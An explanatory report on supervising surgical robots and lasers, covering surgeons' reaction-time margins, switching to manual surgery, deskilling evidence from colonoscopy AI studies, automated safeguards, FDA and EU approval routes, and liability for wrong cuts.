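How far a bone cutter travels before the surgeon responds depends on how fast the robot feeds it through the bone. *Sequential evaluation of a robotic dry-bone resection system using virtual model control* reports the best results in synthetic bone at 1.5 to 2.5 millimetres a second. If the surgeon takes a quarter of a second to respond, the cutter travels about 0.4 to 0.6 millimetres at those speeds. *Identification of milling status based on vibration signals using artificial intelligence* describes an experimental robot for surgery on the spine in the neck that moves its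 cutter at 0.5 millimetres a second, or 0.125 millimetres in the same time. Both rates come from experiments, so a knee robot in a hospital may move at a different speed.

A teleoperated instrument stops when the surgeon's hand does, apart from a small lag in the electronics, but the hand takes a quarter of a second to react. In that time, a needle approaching the retina at half a millimetre a second would travel 0.125 millimetres, most of the depth of an injection. Teleoperation helps because the surgeon sets the speed and can slow down before reaching the dangerous part. A surgeon pushing the Mako's saw can do the same.

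A quarter of a second is also optimistic, because it leaves out the time the surgeon needs to recognise an unexpected fault and decide what to do. The table shows how much further each tool moves during longer delays.

| Tool and speed | 0.25 seconds | 1 second | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASIK laser, 500 pulses a second | 125 pulses | 500 pulses | 1,500 pulses |
| Bone cutter, 2 mm a second | 0.5 mm | 2 mm | 6 mm |
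| Teleoperated needle, 0.5 mm a second | 0.125 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.5 mm |

The surgeon can prevent the harm only if the whole delay is shorter than

distance to the structure at risk / speed of the tool

If a cutter moving at two millimetres a second is two millimetres from a tendon, the surgeon has one second to notice, decide and stop it. The kidney robot cuts at the same speed, but Kilmer and colleagues planned to leave six millimetres of healthy tissue around the tumour, which allows about three seconds. That would be enough time if the surgeon could see the error, but a cut into the tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later, when cancer cells may already have spread.

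During an operation, a surgeon can prevent harm that is visible and develops slowly enough, such as a leg starting to slip, a tendon drifting towards a cutter, or a patient looking away from the light for several seconds. A surgeon can't react in time to stop a single stray laser pulse, or to withdraw a needle when a patient coughs. Only equipment that reacts faster, or precautions such as anaesthesia, can prevent harm in those cases.

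The surgeon has to catch a wrong prescription, another patient's file, a misplaced landmark or a poor registration before the machine starts. The machine will appear to work normally despite the error, so even a surgeon with instant reactions would have no reason to stop it.

### Finishing by hand

Published rates of switching from a knee robot to conventional surgery range from 1 to 22 per cent, according to *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty*. The rate depends on the robot, the patients and the surgeons' experience. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons in Frankfurt switched in five of the first 100 knee replacements with ROBODOC because of technical problems. *Comparative Efficacy and Precision of Robot-Assisted vs. Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, which pooled randomised trials, found that most switches happened while teams were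 new to the robot.

The reasons for stopping show what the surgeon had to notice. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* covers patients whose joints had bled repeatedly. Surgeons abandoned the robot in ten of these knees. In six, the bone was so deformed that the points needed for registration were gone. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the milling. The registration failures were obvious before any cutting, but the tendon problem arose during milling and left the surgeon to finish a partly milled bone, as in many of the abandoned ROBODOC operations.

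To take over from the robot, the surgeon needs conventional instruments within reach and has to know which cuts the robot has finished and whether they are accurate enough to build on. With the Mako, a broken cable in one of the arm's six joints is enough to force a switch to conventional instruments, according to Dretakis and Koutserimpas. A lost wireless connection is less serious, because the team can plug in a cable.

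Of the 521 American reports on robotic hip replacement that Graefe and colleagues analysed, 71 mentioned a switch to manual surgery. The delays described in 146 reports averaged 17.9 minutes, and the longest was an hour. None of the reports described a cancelled operation. These figures cover only reported problems, so they don't show how often surgeons have to take over.

For robots that operate through small openings in the body, the switch can be much more urgent. The robot's arms stand between the surgeon and the patient, and the surgeon is at a console without sterile gloves. If the patient bleeds heavily or the heart stops, the team has to detach the robot quickly and move it away, which is called emergency undocking. In *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) put the rate of switching to manual surgery at about 1 per cent. They also asked 52 members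 of robotic surgery teams in ten countries how an emergency undocking should work.

The panel agreed that the surgeon should announce the undocking and specify which arms to remove. If one arm is controlling the bleeding, the team should repeat aloud that it must stay. All 40 who voted on this agreed that nobody should remove that arm until the bleeding can be controlled another way. Only 28 of the 52 panelists worked in a unit with a formal protocol for undocking in an emergency, and 17 had never experienced one of these undockings.

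Rehearsal helps with events this rare. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams practised a simulated cardiac arrest, and by the third round their average time to start chest compressions had fallen from 58 to 32 seconds. Detaching the robot took 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 with another system, so a team also needs to practise on the machine it uses. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* cites a study in which 20 rehearsals cut the time to switch to open surgery by 55 per cent. Most of the errors came from doing steps in the wrong order. These were all simulations, and nobody has shown how many patients the training saves.

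Some operations have no manual fallback. No surgeon can complete a half-finished LASIK ablation with a blade, or take over from a robot holding a needle still in a retinal vein. In these cases, a second machine or a safe way to postpone the rest of the operation is more useful than a surgeon's readiness to take over.

### Does supervision wear away skill?

Each machine leaves the surgeon out of practice at different skills. A surgeon who always uses the Mako still pushes a saw but no longer lines up the metal cutting blocks, a skill needed when switching to conventional surgery. With TSolution One, the surgeon loses practice at both sawing and lining up the blocks. A surgeon who sews vessels with Symani still chooses every stitch but doesn't have to control tremor or feel the tension in the thread.

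There is more evidence about a visual skill, finding adenomas during colonoscopy. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and doctors look for them by examining the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Afterwards, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

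Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less attentive without it.

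But the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and the heavier workload may have made the doctors less thorough, according to Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to examine more patients from the waiting list. They also acknowledge that rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall.

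Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill can't easily explain a low rate in examinations that used the software. A change in workload or patients could explain both figures, although the doctors may also have looked less carefully with the software on.

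A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent, but their adjusted rates before and after the AI were no different.

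Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after doctors had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any loss of attention might be temporary. The Norwegian trial is also consistent with a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

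Neither study measured how well doctors handle an instrument, so they are better evidence of a supervisor's ability to notice problems than of the ability to take over. For surgeons, the ability to take over may be the bigger concern. Studies that Dretakis and Koutserimpas cite found that surgeons need only 7 to 11 operations to become proficient with the Mako. Those surgeons already knew how to replace a knee by hand, but a trainee who learns with the robot from the start may not know how.

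Trainees' manual practice could shrink quickly. Meneghini cites a figure of 70 per cent for the share of knee replacements in the United States that will use robots in 2030. At that rate, a trainee who takes part in 200 knee replacements would have only 60 in which to learn the conventional method. Trainees who assist at the bedside in teleoperated surgery may also have less to do, because the surgeon at the console can control more of the instruments. Bedside experience still has some value, because surgeons who have had it better understand the assistant's difficulties.

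A robot can also hide the difference in skill between a trainee and an experienced surgeon. In tests on artificial knees by Cosendey and colleagues, the trainee's cuts were as accurate as the experienced surgeons'. This is good for the patient as long as the robot works, but it doesn't show what the trainee could do if the robot stopped halfway.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether a trainee still performs well after the guidance is removed. Training for supervision could also include deliberate faults. An instructor could turn a tracking array by one degree or enter an astigmatism correction with the wrong sign, then record whether and how quickly the trainee noticed. Unlike a count of completed robotic operations, this test would measure the skill that supervision requires.

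### When the machine is the better monitor

A good argument for having machines do more of the watching is that they react faster than people and don't get bored. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) adds that a human supervisor has to watch a robot continuously and predict what it will do next. It proposes instead a robot that estimates its own uncertainty and asks for help when the uncertainty is high. Under Lee and colleagues' definition of Level 4, the robot may ask the surgeon to step in but must be able to finish the procedure even if the surgeon doesn't.

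The argument holds well for speed. The EX500's tracker responds to an eye movement about a hundred times faster than a surgeon could. Kilmer and colleagues give 2 to 8 milliseconds for an automatic stop of their kidney robot's arm. At two millimetres a second, the cutter would move at most 0.016 millimetres in that time, compared with half a millimetre before a person could react. An automatic stop is also more dependable than a surgeon's attention when something blocks the Mako's camera or the bone moves under TSolution One's cutter.

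Robots that operate inside the eye need more protection against patient movement. In the first trial of Luca, the patients were under general anaesthesia with their heads taped in place. According to Retinal Physician, a feature to detect patient movement was still in development. The surgeon can override Luca manually, but a sudden movement by the patient could drive the needle into the retina before the surgeon reacts.

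Automatic safeguards work poorly when the machine doesn't measure the problem. TSolution One stops when the bone moves but not when a tendon does, so the surgeon had to decide to stop in the four knees where a tendon was in the way. A robot's estimate of its own uncertainty helps only if it is high when the robot is likely to be wrong. In the rabbit appendix experiment, the network meant to recognise the phase of the operation was wrong about three-quarters of the time, and the surgeon had to identify the phase.

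Safeguards can also fail together with the machine they protect. Suppose that a robot makes a serious error in one operation in 100, and its alarm misses one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, an undetected error occurs in

1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000 operations

But if half the errors come from a faulty registration that the alarm also relies on, the alarm can't detect them, and the rate is at least

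1/2 × 1/100 = 1 in 200 operations

(These are invented figures.) The nine Australian reports of Mako cuts beyond the planned limits may be failures of this kind.

A human supervisor improves on the machine's alarm only by having information the machine lacks. A surgeon who watches only the Mako's screen relies on the same registration as the alarm and will probably miss the same errors. One who also looks at the bone, feels the ligaments and measures the first cut before making the second may catch them.

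Patients seem to want this kind of involvement. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present even while a robot did the work, and some worried that the surgeon would rely on it too much. A hospital can easily guarantee that the surgeon is in the room, but to make that presence useful, it also has to allow time to check the plan, pauses for independent measurements, and enough manual practice for the surgeon to be able to finish the operation by hand.

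## Device approval and liability

Regulators allow a robot to cut bone or a laser to reshape an eye partly because a trained surgeon approves the plan and can stop the machine. At least in the United States, the amount of evidence they require depends more on which older devices the machine resembles than on how much it does by itself.

### Three routes to the American market

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Makers of class II devices mostly use the 510(k) route, which requires a device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety. Laboratory tests can be enough to show that a device meets these requirements.

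The De Novo route is for a new kind of device that has no predicate but carries only low or moderate risk. The FDA lists the risks and sets "special controls", conditions that also apply to later devices of the same kind. The new device can then serve as a predicate for others.

Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA). The company has to show that the device is safe and effective, using evidence about the device itself that normally includes a study in patients.

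| System | Route and decision | Predicate | Patients studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mako, total knee | 510(k), August 2015 | Mako's partial-knee version | 89, for three months |
| TSolution One, total knee | 510(k), October 2019 | Its own hip version | 115, for three months |
| mBôs | 510(k), March 2025 | Mako, total knee | None reported |
| Symani | De Novo, April 2024 | None | About 125, for 30 days |
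| WaveLight EX500, ray-tracing LASIK | PMA supplement, March 2025 | Not required | 168, for a year |

### What the knee robots had to show

The FDA (2015) cleared the Mako for total knee replacement after a study at three American sites. The study had no comparison group, so Mako Surgical compared its complications with published rates for manual surgery. None of the 89 patients had any of the rare complications on a list chosen for the study. Two patients needed a second operation to remove a foreign body, apparently a tooth from the saw blade, but this complication evidently wasn't on the list.

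TSolution One had a similar study, which Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* reproduces from the FDA's file. THINK Surgical followed 115 patients at six American sites. None had any of seven complications whose published rates add up to 7.6 per cent. If these patients had faced that rate, the chance of seeing no complications at all would have been

(1 − 0.076)¹¹⁵ = 0.0001

so luck is a poor explanation. But the study excluded people with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the same knee, who may be at higher risk.

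Fifteen of the 115 legs (13.0 per cent) ended up more than three degrees from the plan. The company compared this with a published figure of 32 per cent for manual surgery. The comparison is inexact because the published figure was for legs that deviated from a straight line, not from the patient's own plan.

Monogram tested the mBôs on synthetic knees and cadavers. Its summary for the FDA, which Innolitics reproduces, mentions no trial in patients. The company's announcements left unclear who moves the saw. According to the summary, the surgeon advances it towards the patient with a foot pedal and can withdraw it with the pedal or by hand. Evidently a motor feeds the saw into the bone while the surgeon controls the pedal, so the cut is supervised execution. With the Mako, the surgeon moves the saw by hand.

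Monogram nevertheless described the differences from the Mako as "slight" and said they did not affect safety or effectiveness. Citeline's *AI-Powered Robotics* reported that the company was counting on "active" assistance to outperform Stryker's Mako. A company using the 510(k) route has an incentive to stress similarities to the regulator and differences to its customers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the two systems' planning, tracking and boundaries are much alike.

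### What Symani had to show

The FDA (2024) took almost a year to decide on Symani, although the law sets a limit of 120 days. The company, MMI, submitted bench tests, simulated operations, an experiment in 24 rats and results from patients outside the United States. The patient study had no control group. According to Innolitics, it included 24 patients who had tissue transferred to the breast, 31 who had it transferred to an arm or leg, and 70 who had lymphatic surgery. In the first two groups, 64 of 68 joins between blood vessels let blood through at the first attempt.

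The FDA attached more conditions to its approval of Symani than to its clearances of the knee robots. MMI may supply Symani only to hospitals that maintain a training programme for it and ensure that every user completes it. The company must also run two studies, one of lymphatic surgery and one of tissue transfer. Both must include beginners and experienced surgeons using the robot, as well as patients whose surgeons make all the joins by hand. The FDA wants to know how many operations a surgeon needs to become proficient, because longer operations expose patients to more anaesthetic.

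MMI has four years from the approval of each study plan to enrol all the patients. American hospitals can therefore buy the robot before the most informative comparison is finished, although MMI is required to carry it out.

### Why LASIK lasers face a stricter route

Every entry on the FDA's list of LASIK lasers, which goes back to 1998, has a premarket approval (PMA) number. In an archived letter, the FDA says it seized unapproved "black box" lasers and warns that surgeons may use such lasers only in an approved clinical trial.

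The PMA for the ray-tracing treatment required a year of follow-up and limits set in advance, but not a randomised trial. According to the FDA, the limits included 1 per cent of eyes for serious problems unrelated to the flap and 5 per cent for losses of two or more lines on the eye chart.

The FDA also has to approve small changes to a PMA device. According to Beudamed's *Excimer Laser System*, a supplement for an alternative electrical resistor in the Teneo 317 took 77 days. Innolitics reports that a 510(k) application for the Mako's knee system took 30 days in early 2026.

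The surgeon's role is almost the same with a LASIK laser and with TSolution One, so it is odd that only the laser needs premarket approval (PMA).

The main reason is that a 1976 law automatically places a new type of device in class III if it has no equivalent on the market, and excimer lasers for the eye had none. The De Novo route, which could have moved them to a lower class, did not exist until 1997, and until 2012 a company could use it only after failing to get a 510(k) clearance.

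Makers of surgical robots found a predicate more easily. In 1993 the FDA cleared a camera-holding arm through 510(k), which set the precedent. The agency classifies the Mako, the mBôs and the knee version of TSolution One as "stereotaxic instruments", which its regulation describes as rigid frames for positioning probes in the brain, spinal cord or another part of the nervous system. Like such a frame, a robotic bone mill puts a tool in a position calculated from a scan, but it also removes the end of a thigh bone.

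There are also medical reasons to be stricter with the laser. A LASIK patient usually has healthy eyes and could wear glasses instead, so even a small risk of losing sight needs a strong justification. Someone who needs a new knee already has a damaged joint, and a surgeon would otherwise cut the same bone with a hand-held saw. No surgeon can carry out an excimer ablation by hand, so the laser introduced a new operation as well as a new tool. These reasons justify a stricter standard for LASIK, but they do not explain why the mBôs needed no trial in patients.

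### Clinical data and predicate creep

Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 robots, of which 44 had reached the market through 510(k) and five through De Novo. They found clinical test data for only 19 (39 per cent). Even that measure is generous, because it includes robots with data of any quality, and a study like the Mako's, with 89 patients and no control group, would qualify.

The clearances from the Mako to the mBôs look like the predicate creep that worries Lee and colleagues. The Mako's partial-knee version, in which the surgeon guides a burr, was the predicate for its total-knee version, in which the surgeon pushes a saw. The total-knee version was then the predicate for the mBôs, in which a motor feeds the saw. Each step is fairly small, but the mBôs moves the cutting tool itself, a job the surgeon did with the first Mako.

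Suppose that a regulator accepted each new version if its cutting error was no more than 10 per cent larger than its predicate's. After five steps, the error could have grown to

1.1⁵ = 1.61

times the original, although every single comparison had passed. (The FDA uses no fixed margin of this kind, and a new version may just as well be better.) Five steps need not take long. TSolution One's knee system received five clearances between October 2019 and April 2021, one of them in 29 days, according to Innolitics. The last of the five relied on the fourth as its predicate.

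Approved uses can expand in the same way. In 2024 the FDA noted that nobody had established Symani's safety for tissue transfers to the head and neck. By November 2025 the FDA had cleared the robot for transfers to the mouth and scalp, and for freeing vessels as well as joining them. The decision took 110 days, according to the FDA's database. The FDA may have had good evidence for the wider uses, but MMI's deadline for completing the first two studies was still years away.

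### The case for 510(k)

The 510(k) route is cheaper and faster than PMA, and it lets reviewers compare a device with one whose faults they already know. If every software update needed a trial, the next update would often be ready before the trial ended. RACER-Knee appeared 11 years after the Mako was cleared for total knee replacement, and it found no benefit that patients noticed. Most patients might therefore have lost little if clearance had waited for the trial, but surgeons would have had much less experience with the robot and fewer chances to improve it.

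Lee and colleagues warn that premarket approval (PMA) could keep small companies out and leave specialties with small markets further behind. Experience with LASIK partly supports this concern. The Teneo 317 laser was available in more than 50 countries for years before American surgeons could buy it, according to Review of Ophthalmology's *A Look at the Teneo Excimer Laser*. A surgeon who took part in its trial said the FDA had not approved a new excimer laser in well over a decade.

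The arrangement for Symani seems better than either extreme. The company can start selling its robot after limited testing, but it has to train users and compare the robot with manual surgery by a fixed date. The FDA could ask for the same when a new device uses a motor to make a movement that the surgeon made with the predicate device.

### Supervision in the approved use

Companies have to state what a device is for, and the FDA clears it for that purpose. The Mako is intended "to assist the surgeon" by providing software-defined boundaries, and the FDA accepted the same phrase for a later version. TSolution One carries out the plan "under the direction of the surgeon", and its hand control has a stop button that latches mechanically. Symani is for trained physicians to use when the surgeon considers motion scaling appropriate.

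These phrases make the surgeon part of the approved device but don't specify how much the surgeon does. "Direction" can mean pushing a tool or watching it with a finger near a button. THINK Surgical told the FDA that its robot had the same intended use as the Mako, even though its robot drives the cutter and the Mako only confines it.

According to Lee and colleagues, the more autonomous robots now on sale limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and choose what the machine will do. They think this may be adequate for current robots but not for ones that make more of their own decisions. The surgeon would still carry the burden but have less control.

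A robot that decides what to do also raises a question about who should regulate it. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, which in the United States is mainly a matter for state licensing boards and professional bodies. A robot that examined a patient's tissue and chose what to remove would be making the kind of judgement that surgeons need a licence to make. Lee and colleagues therefore want medical societies to help the FDA and engineers decide how to evaluate such machines. Cutting tests on artificial bone can show whether a robot follows a plan, but they can't show whether it chooses a good plan.

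### Proposals for more autonomous robots

The FDA appears to have published no guidance specifically on autonomous surgery. Its guidance on AI devices covers "predetermined change control plans", in which a company describes future software changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

*Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* is a draft white paper by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons. It proposes three tiers of risk. Anything that can start an irreversible action independently would be in the highest tier and need De Novo or PMA review as well as randomised trials. They argue that a surgeon may have no time to correct bad guidance during an operation, whereas a doctor often has time to check a computer's diagnosis.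 One co-author, Binita Ashar, signed the FDA's decision on Symani.

The tiers need clearer boundaries. The draft puts "semi-autonomous instruments that require human oversight" in the middle tier and "autonomous or semi-autonomous surgical systems" in the top tier. TSolution One fits both descriptions, so it is unclear whether the device would need a randomised trial.

In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) suggest that robots with higher levels of autonomy should perhaps go into class III. Reviewers disagree about the levels, so a rule that named specific functions, such as driving a cutter or choosing where to cut, would be easier to apply.

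### European rules

In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer gets it after an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation, which can, under strict conditions, draw on published studies of an equivalent device.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, surgical lasers and robots that cut bone would normally both belong to class IIb, the second-highest class, so the American difference in classification largely disappears. The regulation puts a treatment device in the highest class, III, if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient. Automated defibrillators are one of the regulation's examples, and a robot that identified a tumour and decided where to cut might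 well fall under the same rule.

Some devices have reached the European market first. MUSA got its CE mark in 2019, and its maker was still seeking FDA clearance in 2024, according to MedTech Dive. TSolution One also had a CE mark before THINK Surgical applied for US clearance to market it for knee replacement (Becker's Spine Review, *Think Surgical submits 510(k) application for TKR robot*).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will add a duty of human oversight. It generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They are due to apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

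The Act would clearly cover a learned policy like SRT-H, but it may not cover a robot that only follows a fixed path, because such software may not meet the Act's definition of AI. For a covered system, a stop button alone would not satisfy the duty, since the surgeon must also have enough information to know when to press it.

### Who is liable for a wrong cut

If an active robot mills three millimetres too much from a patient's shin bone and the patient needs another operation, they could have a claim against the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer, depending on the cause.

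A surgeon is negligent if a reasonably careful surgeon would have acted differently. It would be negligent, for example, to approve a plan with an obviously misplaced landmark, skip a registration check or fail to stop when the leg visibly slips. If a faulty sensor gives the robot wrong data and nothing looks wrong, the surgeon probably isn't negligent for missing the fault.

Surgeons also have to explain the risks beforehand. In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman who suffered nerve damage after a hip operation with ROBODOC. The court accepted that surgeons may use a new method, but held that they must tell patients it may carry unknown risks. The woman still lost, because her doctors had warned her about nerve damage, the risk that occurred.

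A hospital can be liable if it lets an untrained surgeon use a surgical robot or fails to maintain the robot. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State considered the case of a man who suffered serious complications after prostate surgery with a da Vinci robot. His surgeon was using the robot for the first time without an experienced colleague supervising. A jury had found for the manufacturer, but the court ordered a new trial because the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers. The court reasoned that a hospital needs those warnings to decide who may use the robot.

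The manufacturer can be liable for a faulty design, a badly made part or inadequate warnings. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a THINK Surgical employee controls much of TSolution One during the operation.

Proving a defect can be difficult. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during prostate surgery, and the surgeon had to finish without it. The patient sued the manufacturer over his later injuries but had no expert to show that a defect had caused them. A federal court dismissed his case without a trial, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2010. Someone injured by an active robot would face a similar problem, since a cut that is too deep could come from the plan, the registration, a sensor or the cutter. Guzman and colleagues add that responsibility is unclear when one company makes the hardware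 and another the software.

The EU has tried to make such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the product is defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely.

In the United States, a device's route to market also affects when patients can sue its maker. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue under state law over a device with a 510(k) clearance, because that route focuses on equivalence rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked most such claims over devices with a PMA, because the FDA has already judged their safety. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for example by building a device that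 departs from the approved design. The maker of a LASIK laser therefore faces a harder approval process than the maker of a bone-milling robot, but has more protection in court.

SRT-H has operated only on organs outside the body, so no court has had to decide who is liable when a robot like it injures a patient. Khanna and colleagues leave open whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the surgeon should be liable for such a robot's errors. As the surgeon does less, fewer of the surgeon's own acts can be negligent, and more of the responsibility should move to the hospital that chose the robot and the company that designed how it makes decisions. But if the FDA required a PMA for autonomous robots, *Riegel* would block many claims against that company. An injured patient could then have no claim against the surgeon, who had done nothing wrong, or against the manufacturer, which the law protected.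 Congress could close this gap by letting patients sue over PMA devices or by creating a compensation fund.
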